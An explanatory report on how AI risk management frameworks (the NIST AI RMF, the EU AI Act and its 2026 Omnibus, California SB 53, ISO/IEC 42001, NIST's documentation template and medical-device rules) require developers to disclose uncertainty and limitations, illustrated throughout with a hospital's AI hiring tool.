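# Uncertainty and Transparency Obligations in AI Risk Management Frameworks

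## What the frameworks are and how a disclosure duty is built

An AI risk management framework is a law, code, standard or company policy that sets out how an organisation should identify, measure, handle and report the risks of an AI system. Most of these frameworks contain disclosure duties, which require one party to give specified information to another by a set time. Much of this information concerns things the developer does not know for certain, such as how often the system makes mistakes, whether the test that counted them was a good one, and how much harm could follow.

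Disclosure matters because the organisation that builds an AI system (the developer, or "provider" in EU law) is often not the one that uses it (the deployer). Suppose a hospital buys a hiring tool that reads and scores job applications. The software company that built the tool knows which applications it was trained on and how it was tested. The hospital knows who applies for its jobs and what its recruiters do with a low score, but a nurse it rejects has none of this information. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this split among the obstacles to measuring risk, because developer and deployer may use metrics that do not match and the developer "may not be transparent about the risk metrics or methodologies it used".

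### Where the duties came from

Researchers began the practice of publishing such information. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with answers to a list of questions about who collected it, why, how, and which uses to avoid. They took the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2019) proposed a similar short document for trained models, giving a model's intended uses, the data used to test it, results broken down by group, such as age or sex, and caveats. The template includes a place to report how much the results vary, and confidence intervals are one of the suggested ways to do so.

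Both were proposals from researchers to their peers. A developer could skip any question, or the whole card, and no one had to check the answers. Lawmakers and regulators later kept much of the format. The EU's Code of Practice includes a form for documenting models. California's SB 53 lets a company meet its duty to publish by putting the required information in a model card or a "system card", the longer report that AI companies now issue with a new model.

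### The main frameworks

Congress called for the NIST framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page gives 26 January 2023 as the release date. The framework has four functions. GOVERN covers policies, roles and accountability across the organisation. MAP establishes what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect. MEASURE covers testing, and MANAGE covers what to do about the risks found, including whether to go ahead with the system. The functions contain 72 subcategories, each a sentence or two describing a desirable outcome. NIST describes the framework as voluntary, lets organisations pick among the subcategories, and sets no level of acceptable risk.

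NIST is revising the *AI RMF*, but version 1.0 remains the only finished version. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on NIST's web edition of the *AI RMF 1.0*. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The emblem on the draft's announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

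The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law in every member state. Its central category is the "high-risk" system, and a system can qualify in two ways. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys, and AI is high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product that is covered by one of these laws and needs an outside conformity assessment. The provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions for use that include the system's known limits.

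The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and serve as a base for other companies' products. Their providers must keep documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and must supply information to those companies. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it and reduce the risks it poses across the Union. Article 50 requires that people be told, for instance, when they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake.

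These layers can all apply to the same product. If the hiring tool runs on a large language model and chats with applicants, the model's maker must give documentation to the tool's vendor, the vendor must give instructions for use to the hospital, and Article 50 requires the vendor to make sure applicants learn that they are chatting with an AI system.

The layers take effect on different dates, however, and some of those dates changed in the summer of 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply. It postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to its recitals, the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were behind schedule.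 The amended timetable, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, keeps 2 August 2025 as the start date for the duties on general-purpose models.

Most of Article 50 still applies from 2 August 2026. The one exception concerns Article 50(2), which requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the other Article 50 duties were not deferred.

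The Omnibus also clarified a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market before the new start date. The Act will apply to such a system only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the system counts as on the market from the date the first unit of that type and model went on sale. On that reading, a vendor who lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 could go on selling the identical tool to private employers for years without ever owing them instructions for use. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Software that never changes is rare, so the size of the gap depends on whether retraining the model or replacing it with a newer one counts as a significant design change.

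The Commission may further reduce the duties for Annex I products. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where it will limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because a sector's own law already protects people equally well. Those duties include the Article 13 duty to supply instructions for use.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 turns the Act's general duties on models into specific commitments. Independent experts drafted it at the Commission's invitation. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for models with systemic risk only, safety and security. Signing is optional. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show it some other way. In the summer of 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. However, the European Union noted in the Omnibus that such codes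 have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A presumption of conformity would oblige regulators to treat a signatory as compliant until they had shown otherwise.

The closest US counterpart to the EU's rules on models is a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 29 September 2025. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), gave its effective date as 1 January 2026 and expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework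 for handling catastrophic risk, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The vendor of the hiring tool is well outside the law's scope, though the maker of the underlying language model may be covered.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality management. It sets requirements for an organisation's policies, risk assessments and records. An annex lists controls to choose from, including some about information for users and other interested parties. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation conforms. The certificate is evidence that the vendor has a process for deciding what to tell its customers, but hardly any evidence that the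 tool scores applicants well. The standard binds only those who agree to it, for example when a hospital's purchase contract requires certification.

The last group consists of the safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each framework lists dangerous capabilities (help with making biological weapons is the usual example), sets thresholds for them, and describes the safeguards the company plans to have in place once a model crosses one. Companies can rewrite these frameworks, but SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to have one, publish it and follow it.

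| Framework | Legal force | Status and dates, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Voluntary | Released 26 January 2023; draft successor out for comment since 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | Applies since 2 August 2025; models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50 notices | Binding | Applies since 2 August 2026; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
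| AI Act, high-risk uses (Annex III) | Binding | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk products (Annex I) | Binding | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, open to certification | Published December 2023 |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | Voluntary, except where SB 53 applies | First published September 2023 |

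As of December 2026, a hospital that buys a hiring tool has no right under the AI Act to instructions for use. It will gain that right in a year if the vendor's product is new enough.

### The six parts of a disclosure duty

These documents are easier to compare one duty at a time than as a whole. A complete disclosure duty specifies six things: who discloses, what they disclose, to whom, when, with what legal force, and how the truth of the statement is checked.

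A provision of SB 53, codified in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), requires a large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, implement it, "comply with" it and post it prominently on its website. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

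The speaker is the large frontier developer, so a smaller company with an equally capable model doesn't have to publish this document. The subject is the developer's own approach to a list of matters. The audience is anyone with an internet connection, and the duty has the force of a statute. The timing comes from outside the sentence, from the law's effective date and the next subdivision, which requires a yearly review and publication of any material change within 30 days. The check on truth comes partly from the words "comply with", which let outsiders measure the company's conduct against the published text, and partly from a later subdivision that forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

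The duty requires the developer to describe how it approaches thresholds, but this does not ensure that the thresholds are good. An accurate account satisfies that part of the provision whether the approach is strict or lax.

In the NIST framework, subcategory MEASURE 2.5 covers whether a system works outside the conditions its developer built it for. Its second sentence provides that "limitations of the generalizability" beyond those conditions "are documented". The subject is clear and useful, but the other five parts are missing. The passive verb leaves the speaker unidentified, there is no reader or deadline, the framework is voluntary, and nobody checks compliance. If the vendor trained its hiring tool on applications for warehouse jobs and never tried it on nurses, a note to that effect in the vendor's own files would meet the wording of MEASURE 2.5, and the hospital might never see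 it.

The usual verb in NIST's subcategories is "documented". Documentation is a precondition of disclosure and is easy to mistake for it. A few subcategories go further, such as MANAGE 4.3, which calls for organisations to communicate incidents and errors to the people concerned, including affected communities.

The recipient and timing of a disclosure deserve as much attention as its content, because they determine what anyone can do with the information. Suppose a hospital is buying a hiring tool that gives low scores to 15% of the applicants who would have done the job well. If the hospital learns this before it signs the contract, it can buy something else. If it finds out a month after installation, it can still tell its recruiters to reread the low-scoring applications. If only a regulator gets the figure, on request and after a complaint, it may help settle the complaint but won't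 help the people rejected in the meantime. Applicants who never learn that a tool scored them have no reason to complain.

### Four meanings of "uncertainty"

The subject of a duty can be vague even when the other five parts are exact, and the vaguest is "uncertainty". NIST uses the word in several senses within one document. In the MEASURE chapter, it applies to test scores, and performance assessments should come with "associated measures of uncertainty". In the opening chapter, it is a property of the systems, which have "inherent limitations and uncertainties". In the MAP chapter, it is a condition of the people managing the risk, who cannot anticipate harms well when each sees only part of the supply chain. A company could satisfy a reader who had one sense in mind without addressing the others.

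The hiring tool shows four things worth keeping apart.

Random error comes from testing on a limited sample. Say the vendor runs the tool on 400 past applications and its verdict matches the recruiters' verdict on 340 of them, or 85%. Another 400 applications would have given a slightly different figure. The standard way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With the simplest formula the margin is

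$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{400}} \approx 0.035,$$

so the interval runs from about 81.5% to 88.5%. Testing on four times as many applications would halve the margin. Of the four this is the easiest to reduce to a number, and the number is cheap to produce.

Doubt about validity is doubt about whether the test measures the right thing. The vendor measured how often the tool agreed with recruiters, but the hospital wants to know who will be a good nurse. If the recruiters tended to pass over people with career gaps, the tool scores higher for doing the same. A million more test applications would shrink the confidence interval almost to nothing without fixing this problem. A tool tested on warehouse staff and sold for choosing nurses has the same problem. NIST's framework mentions validity as "construct validation" in MAP 2.3 and again in MEASURE 2.5, but no formula turns doubt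 about validity into a margin of error, so somebody has to argue for the test in words and somebody else has to be in a position to disagree.

The size of a risk is also uncertain. NIST defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and a test score measures neither. Suppose the hospital gets 10,000 applications a year, 2,000 of them from people who would do the job well. If the tool wrongly gives low scores to between 5% and 15% of those 2,000, it affects 100 to 300 people a year. How many of them miss out on a job depends on whether recruiters reread low-scoring applications. The harm to them is greater if every other hospital in the region has bought the same tool, because the same people are then turned away everywhere. Most of this uncertainty comes from facts outside the test. MAP 5.1 calls for organisations to document the likelihood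 and magnitude of each impact they identify, but it doesn't mention giving a range for either. Organisations can at least count past cases when they estimate hiring risks. There may be no past cases of a language model helping somebody build a weapon, so estimates of that risk rest largely on judgement.

The last meaning concerns a single output. The tool reads one nurse's application and reports a 70% chance that she is suitable. That figure is the tool's confidence, which is separate from the 85% on the vendor's test. Whether to believe it depends on calibration, which means that about 70% of all the applicants given a score of 70% should turn out to be suitable. No one can check that on a single applicant, so a claim about calibration is itself a test result, subject to random error and doubts about validity. A calibrated tool also isn't necessarily useful. In the hospital above, where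 2,000 out of 10,000 applicants would do well, a program that gave every applicant a score of 20% would be perfectly calibrated overall but would not help anyone choose between two of them. Information about a single output is most useful to the recruiter who sees the score. MAP 2.2 comes closest to covering it, by calling for documentation of a system's "knowledge limits" in enough detail to help people make decisions. A system with such limits can still show 70% for an application unlike any in its training data.

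## What developers must tell deployers about a system's limits

A limitation is a known condition under which a system performs badly or has not been shown to work. A hospital's hiring tool, for example, might misread scanned CVs or give low scores to nurses whose diplomas come from a country missing from its test data. If the hospital knows this in advance, its recruiters can handle those applications themselves. All the main frameworks cover limitations, but only some require the vendor to tell deployers about them, and most contain little about limits that the vendor never looked for.

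### NIST's subcategories and the ISO controls

Four subcategories in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) deal directly with limits. MAP 2.2 covers a system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output. An entry for the hiring tool might state that the software cannot check whether a nurse's registration is still valid, so a recruiter has to look it up.

Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation picks ways to measure the risks it has identified, starting with the most significant, and documents any that "will not – or cannot – be measured". NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the Playbook of suggestions that accompanies the framework, adds that organisations should justify each omission and record the metrics they considered but did not use. This helps a buyer distinguish risks the vendor could not measure from those it chose not to. For example, a vendor selling a hospital software to screen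 nursing applications has no easy way to measure how many nurses never apply because they have heard that software reads the applications. But it could measure how the tool treats applicants over 55, and if it skipped that test to save money, the hospital can ask for it or run it.

MEASURE 2.5, on how far results generalise beyond the conditions of development, works best alongside MEASURE 2.3, which calls for organisations to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to the deployment setting. The vendor should test on something close to the hospital's own applications, then record how far beyond them the result holds. The Playbook calls this external validity and suggests assessing it for every measurement. It describes current systems as brittle and says they "do not transfer well outside of the training environment". If that is right, nearly every system has limits to record under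 MEASURE 2.5, and a blank entry probably means that nobody checked.

MANAGE 1.4 covers the residual risk to a system's buyers and end users. It is the only one of the four that mentions buyers, and it mentions them as people at risk. Like MEASURE 2.5, it calls only for documentation. NIST defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which is hard to apply literally because the risk of overlooking a good nurse and the risk of leaking her home address have no common unit. A list of the risks would be more useful to the hospital than a total.

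The controls in ISO/IEC 42001 come closer to a duty to inform. They call for an organisation to determine what information its system's users need and provide it, and to prepare technical documentation for each group that needs it, such as customers or regulators. The accompanying guidance suggests including the system's limitations and accuracy. However, the organisation decides what its users need, and it can leave out a control if it records a justification. An auditor could fault a vendor that never considered what to tell hospitals, but would find it harder to fault one that considered the matter and decided to tell them very little.

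### Instructions for use under the AI Act

Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, high-risk AI systems in the EU must come with instructions for use that deployers can understand. The information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". These requirements are hard to meet together because a complete account of a system's limits is rarely concise.

Several of the mandatory items concern limits. The provider must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which it tested and validated the system and which deployers can expect, along with circumstances that could change that level. It must describe circumstances in which normal use or reasonably foreseeable misuse may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. "When appropriate", it must also report performance for specific groups of people and give relevant information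 about the training and test data. Other items cover human oversight, maintenance, the system's expected lifetime and any changes the provider has planned.

The vendor's 85% came from its own test. The hospital wants to know what figure to expect on its own applications, and if these differ from the test applications, the two figures will differ too. A vendor that only copies its test score into the instructions omits the harder part of the item, the performance "which can be expected".

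The wording also differs between items, which could cause trouble. The provider must disclose "known and foreseeable circumstances" for accuracy, but "known or foreseeable" ones for risks to people. Read literally, the accuracy item would leave out a problem that the provider should have foreseen but didn't know about. The more natural reading is that both items cover known circumstances as well as foreseeable ones, since an accuracy rule would do little for deployers if providers could leave out any problem they didn't know about.

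Article 15 also requires the provider to declare the accuracy level and the metrics behind it in the instructions, as the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page confirms. The Act doesn't set a minimum score for a hiring tool or prescribe a metric. The vendor could declare 85% agreement with recruiters, or it could declare the share of shortlisted applicants who were still in the job a year later, which would be more relevant and probably less flattering. *Article 15* leaves the choice of measurement methods to future work and instructs the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks. Robustness is even harder to state briefly, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal challenges and shortcomings in the Article's provisions on it.

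Neither Article mentions a sample size or a margin of error, so an accuracy level based on 40 applications and one based on 40,000 can look the same in the instructions. The best argument for including a margin comes from the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law but that impose no duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* page urges providers to communicate performance in a way "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". An 85% accuracy level reported without a margin arguably misleads if it is based on 40 applications, because the true figure could easily be below 75%.

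Annex IV also requires the provider to prepare a second, much longer document, the technical documentation, before selling the system and to keep it ready for the authorities. It includes the testing procedures, dated and signed test reports, foreseeable unintended outcomes, an explanation of why the chosen performance metrics suit the system, and accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used. Annex IV requires all of this only "as applicable", but it doesn't add the "when appropriate" that Article 13 attaches to group performance in the instructions. A regulator could therefore find in the file that the tool does worse on nurses trained abroad, while the hospital that rejected those nurses had instructions with no such figure. The provider would have to argue that leaving the figure out was appropriate, which would be difficult if the gap was large.

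### What the maker of the underlying model owes the vendor

A vendor can only pass on the limits it knows about, and if its tool runs on someone else's language model, many of the tool's limits come from that model. Under Article 53(1)(b), the maker of a general-purpose model must keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give these companies a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the purpose similarly.

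The minimum contents listed in Annex XII do little to inform a vendor of a model's limits. They cover the tasks the model is meant for, its release date, architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, its licence, the technical means of integrating it, and information on the data. The list does not include test results or known failures. A vendor could receive every item and still not know that the model invents an employment date whenever a CV leaves one out. The general duty to provide a good understanding still applies, so the model's maker cannot safely stop at the list, but a vendor who wants more has to rely on that general wording. Article 53 also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, which the maker can cite in response.

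Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty if they carry no systemic risk and their makers publish the weights and basic information about the architecture and use. The vendor of a hiring tool built on such a model may get no account of the model's limits. The vendor must still give the hospital full instructions, so it has to find those limits itself.

The Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice puts these duties into a Model Documentation Form, which lists the required information and marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Like Annex XII, the form concentrates on the model's properties, distribution, intended use, training data and energy use, and it has no separate field for limitations or test scores. The chapter partly makes up for this by committing signatories to publish a contact point and supply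 further information that a downstream company needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days of a request. This helps a vendor that already suspects a problem with employment dates more than one that does not know what to ask.

For models with systemic risk, Annex XI requires the provider to document its evaluation results and its method for identifying limitations. The provider gives this documentation to the AI Office on request, but the vendor has no right to see it.

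### NIST's documentation template

NIST's draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out templates for documenting datasets and models in public, in more detail than the AI Act's annexes or NIST's own subcategories. NIST released the draft (NIST AI 300-1) in July 2026 and invited comments until 16 September. It plans to submit a final version to the US committee that takes part in international AI standards work, and the committee could propose it as the basis for an ISO/IEC standard. Use of the templates is voluntary, and "shall" in the draft means only that a document must follow the rule to claim conformance.

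The model template has eight main fields: identifying information, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Each is designated as required, recommended or optional. Developers must fill in required fields for a document to conform. They should fill in recommended fields under most circumstances, but a document can conform without them. There is no particular expectation for optional fields. In the basic template, only identifying information is required and only governance is recommended. Intended use and evaluation are optional.

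More detailed rules come from profiles, which anyone can write to adapt the template to a type of model, an industry or a country. A profile can add fields and subfields, and it can raise a field from optional to recommended or required, but it cannot lower a field's designation or contradict the template. It can also attach conditions, such as requiring a field only for datasets with personal information. Limitations appear in the draft's default profile for models.

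| Field in the default model profile | Designation |
|---|---|
| Description of the model | Required |
| Licence | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms; otherwise recommended |
| Limitations | Recommended if the developer knows of likely uses for which the model is technically ill suited; otherwise optional |
| Out-of-scope use | Optional |
| Training data limitations | Optional |
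| Performance limitations | Recommended if evaluation has revealed limits that users might not notice; otherwise optional |
| Evaluation metrics and results | Recommended |
| Evaluation reliability, including uncertainty estimates and confidence intervals | Optional |
| Risk and impact analyses | Recommended if there is a public record of harm traced to this model or similar ones; otherwise optional |

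The template labels both limitations fields "conditionally recommended". It gives the field for uncertainty estimates an even weaker label, although, according to the draft's note on that field, such information helps readers judge whether performance claims "are stable enough to support deployment decisions".

The default profile requires every document to include only identifying information, a short description of the model and a version number for the document itself. A vendor that licenses its model to others must add the licence terms. Amironesei and Dunietz confirm that a claim of conformity stays valid when a recommended field is empty, so a vendor could meet these requirements, leave out every test result and every known failure, and still truthfully claim that its document conforms to a NIST profile.

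The designations are also stricter for datasets than for models. If there is a public record of harm traced to a dataset or to similar ones, the default dataset profile requires a risk analysis, but for a model with the same record the analysis is only recommended. The draft doesn't explain the difference, and it is hard to think of a good reason for it, since people mostly encounter the model.

The rules on placement are stricter than the rules on content. If a document contains information that matches a field, that field must be present and contain the information or a reference to it. A developer therefore can't mention a known failure in a paragraph about the model's design and omit the limitations field. This makes documents easier to compare, because a hospital considering three vendors can look in the same place in each.

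The draft leaves two gaps for a buyer like the hospital. First, it covers models and datasets but not complete systems, which is what the hospital buys. If the tool hides every application that scores below 40 from recruiters, that cut-off could do more harm than any weakness in the model, but the template has no field for it. NIST left whole systems for later because practices for documenting them are less mature. Second, the draft covers documents for the general public, which NIST expects to be less thorough than those for customers and regulators. Developers have legitimate reasons to leave details out of public documents, such as protecting personal data or keeping information from attackers, but a hospital that relies only on the public document may miss information it could have got by asking.

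Profiles can set stricter requirements than the weak defaults. A group of hospitals could write its own profile for hiring models and require the limitations, performance limitations and reliability fields. Under the draft's rules, it would also have to require the fields that contain them, which are intended use and evaluation. A vendor that left any of these fields blank could still claim conformity with the default profile, but not with the hospitals' profile. A certification scheme could also be stricter than the defaults by treating every recommendation as a requirement.

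### Stricter examples from medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for more in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. The draft recommends that the information supplied with a device describe the data used to develop and test it, its performance overall and for relevant patient groups, and its known limitations, such as a condition that was rare in the training data. It also includes a sample model card and calls for confidence intervals around performance estimates. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, but most of these devices need the agency's clearance before sale, and its reviewers read the labelling. A manufacturer that omits a device's limitations can therefore expect questions while it is waiting for clearance.

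A second set of rules covers prediction tools inside electronic health records, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The federal office for health IT issued them in January 2024 as part of its certification programme for record systems. They required developers of certified software to make 31 "source attributes" available to users for each predictive tool they supplied. These included inappropriate settings and uses, known limitations, how the developer tested for fairness, and whether anyone had tested the tool on outside data, with the results. For several of these, including outside testing, the software had to show users when the information was missing. A doctor could then see that nobody had tested the sepsis tool outside the hospitals that supplied its training data.

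That last requirement sets the health-IT rule apart from NIST's template, which lets developers omit empty optional fields, and from the AI Act, which has no general rule for marking gaps. In December 2025 the office proposed removing the health-IT rule's requirements as part of a wider effort to cut regulation.

The same hospital could therefore have learned far more about the software that scores its patients than about the software that scores its job applicants. This is partly because medicine already had regulators who read test results and a habit of reporting trial populations, and AI rules could build on both. Hiring has anti-discrimination law but no tradition of approving products before sale.

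### A limitations entry, written twice

Suppose the vendor tested its tool on 400 applications sent to employers in Germany, and a hospital in Austria is thinking of buying it. The language is the same, but the nursing qualifications have different names and histories. The vendor might write this:

> Performance may vary between regions and applicant groups. Users should apply appropriate professional judgement.

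The entry is concise and contains nothing false, but the hospital can't learn from it that the test covered one country, what the tool gets wrong, or which applications need judgement. A recruiter with 10,000 applications a year cannot apply extra judgement to all of them, and would have no reason to buy the tool if they had to.

A usable version takes a paragraph:

> The vendor tested this tool on 400 applications to employers in Germany. Its verdict matched the recruiter's in 340 (85%). It matched in 27 of the 38 applications where the applicant's main qualification came from outside Germany (71%, 95% confidence interval about 57% to 85%). In 9 of the other 11, the tool gave a low score to someone the recruiter had shortlisted. The vendor has not tested the tool on applications to employers in any other country. Recruiters should read applications with non-German qualifications in full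 and ignore the score. These figures measure agreement with recruiters and do not show who went on to do the job well.

The small sample leaves a wide interval, but the hospital can still act on the result. Almost all its applicants have Austrian qualifications, so the advice to ignore the score would apply to almost all of them. The hospital should buy something else or ask the vendor for a test on Austrian applications before deciding.

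The vague entry does not meet Article 13. It gives no accuracy level or metric, and it alludes to circumstances that affect accuracy without naming the one the vendor knows about. It is therefore neither "complete" nor "clear", as the article requires. According to the recital on instructions for use (artificialintelligenceact.eu), deployers of a system should also be able to "comprehend its strengths and limitations". They could not do so from this entry, because its two sentences would fit any product on the market.

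The longer entry is much better. It gives a metric, a result, a figure for an affected group, a condition that lowers accuracy and a measure for human oversight. It still isn't enough on its own. Article 13 also requires the vendor to describe circumstances that may lead to risks to fundamental rights. Applicants with foreign diplomas are more likely to be immigrants, so the vendor should add that relying on the score could lead to ethnic discrimination. The vendor also hasn't stated the accuracy an Austrian hospital can expect, because it doesn't know.

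The vague entry is about the model's performance and reliability, so it fits the NIST template's description of the limitations field, and a document containing it could conform to the default profile. A document with no limitations field could also conform. The draft recommends, but does not require, that developers provide technically precise, evidence-based information, which the vague entry is not.

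The longer entry would have to be split up. The lower figure for non-German qualifications belongs under performance limitations, the confidence interval under evaluation reliability, and the advice to ignore certain scores under limitations or out-of-scope use. The German origin of the test data belongs in the evaluation dataset's documentation, where the dataset profile has a limitations field for "coverage gaps". A careful reader could put the pieces together, and software could compare them across vendors, but the single paragraph is better for a recruiter.

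### Whether the duties reward not looking

The vendor could write the longer entry only because it had counted the 38 applications with foreign qualifications separately. If it had stopped at the overall 85%, it would have had one less problem to disclose. A duty to disclose known limits seems to give vendors a reason to know as little as possible, and a careful vendor may lose the sale to a careless one that discloses no limits.

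This objection applies fully to the NIST template. The template recommends completing the limitations field only when the developer "knows of" an unsuitable use, and the performance limitations field only when evaluation procedures "have revealed" a problem. A vendor that never tests its system on foreign qualifications meets neither condition on that point, and the template does not require it to test.

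The AI Act's standard is better because what is "foreseeable" doesn't depend on what a particular vendor happened to notice. Anyone who builds software to read diplomas can foresee that it may do badly on kinds of diplomas that were rare in its training data, so the vendor should disclose that possibility even if it hasn't tested for it. It is unclear how much foresight the law will require, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet and no court has interpreted them.

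The Act also requires the provider to look for the system's limits. Under Article 9, it must identify foreseeable risks and test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Under Article 10, training and test data must reflect the geographical setting in which the provider intends the system to be used, and the provider must identify gaps in the data and decide how to address them. After the sale, it must collect and analyse data on the system's performance. A provider that relies only on German data when it offers its tool to Austrian hospitals has probably broken Article 10. Disclosing the missing Austrian test in the instructions would not cure the breach and would be evidence of it.

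This gives the vendor a reason to narrow the intended purpose instead, by declaring that the tool is only for applications with German qualifications. The vendor's testing duties then cover only those applications, and since deployers must follow the instructions for use, an Austrian hospital that uses the tool anyway takes on much of the responsibility. That is fair if the hospital reads the restriction before it buys, but it would be unfair if the vendor's sales staff were also promoting the tool in Vienna. The Act therefore defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's promotional and sales materials as well as by the instructions, so a vendor that produced a brochure for Austrian hospitals would have to test the tool for Austria too.

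Verification is the weak point, because providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance before sale, with no outside body involved, and their test reports stay in their files unless an authority asks for them. The Act doesn't specify how many applications a provider must test or how finely it must break down the results. A provider could test a few dozen Austrian applications, find nothing conclusive and report nothing. The testing duties make deliberate ignorance unlawful in the clearest cases, but a limited test that finds no problems is much harder to challenge.

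A vendor can keep its list of known problems short by not looking for any. NIST's voluntary MEASURE 1.1 deals with this more directly than the binding law does, because it calls for a record of what the organisation chose not to measure and why. The health-IT rule had a similar effect when it required software to show that outside test results were unavailable. A hospital can achieve the same through a contract that requires the vendor to list the countries, qualifications and groups of applicants it tested, with the number of applications in each. The vendor could then add to the list only by running more tests or by lying.

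## What users and affected people must be told

A hospital that buys an AI hiring tool can require the vendor by contract to list every test it ran. A nurse who applies for a job there has no contract with the vendor, so what she learns about the tool depends mostly on what the law requires others to tell her. Under the AI Act, she must mainly be told that AI was involved. If the decision goes against her, she can also ask for an explanation. The Act does not expressly require anyone to tell her how often the tool is wrong about applicants like her.

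### Notices that a machine is involved

The European Commission's *Article 50* page gives the current form of the article's four duties. Providers of systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative systems must mark the output so that software can detect it. Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to an emotion recognition system or a system that categorizes them by biometric data, such as their faces. Deployers must also label deepfakes and any AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, although the text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. People must receive all this information by their first interaction or exposure.

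The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that a chatbot's notice must make explicit the "artificial, non-human nature" of what the person is talking to. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is the word "assistant" or a statement that the system "uses LLMs". An AI agent, which can book, buy or negotiate for somebody, must also disclose whom it is acting for.

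One prominent notice is usually enough, but the guidelines expect periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as health or financial advice and conversations with children. These reminders only repeat that the person is dealing with an AI, so someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine dose might see several without learning how often it gets doses wrong.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, suggests that a notice telling people AI is in use will help them "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". That works only for people who already know how reliable the system is. If one chatbot gets 95% of medical questions right and another gets 60%, both can carry the same notice. A person who thinks computers don't make mistakes may even trust the answers more after reading it. For emotion recognition, the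 Commission does not even require the notice to state the system's purpose. A caller to an insurance company could learn that software is analysing her emotions, but not why or how accurately.

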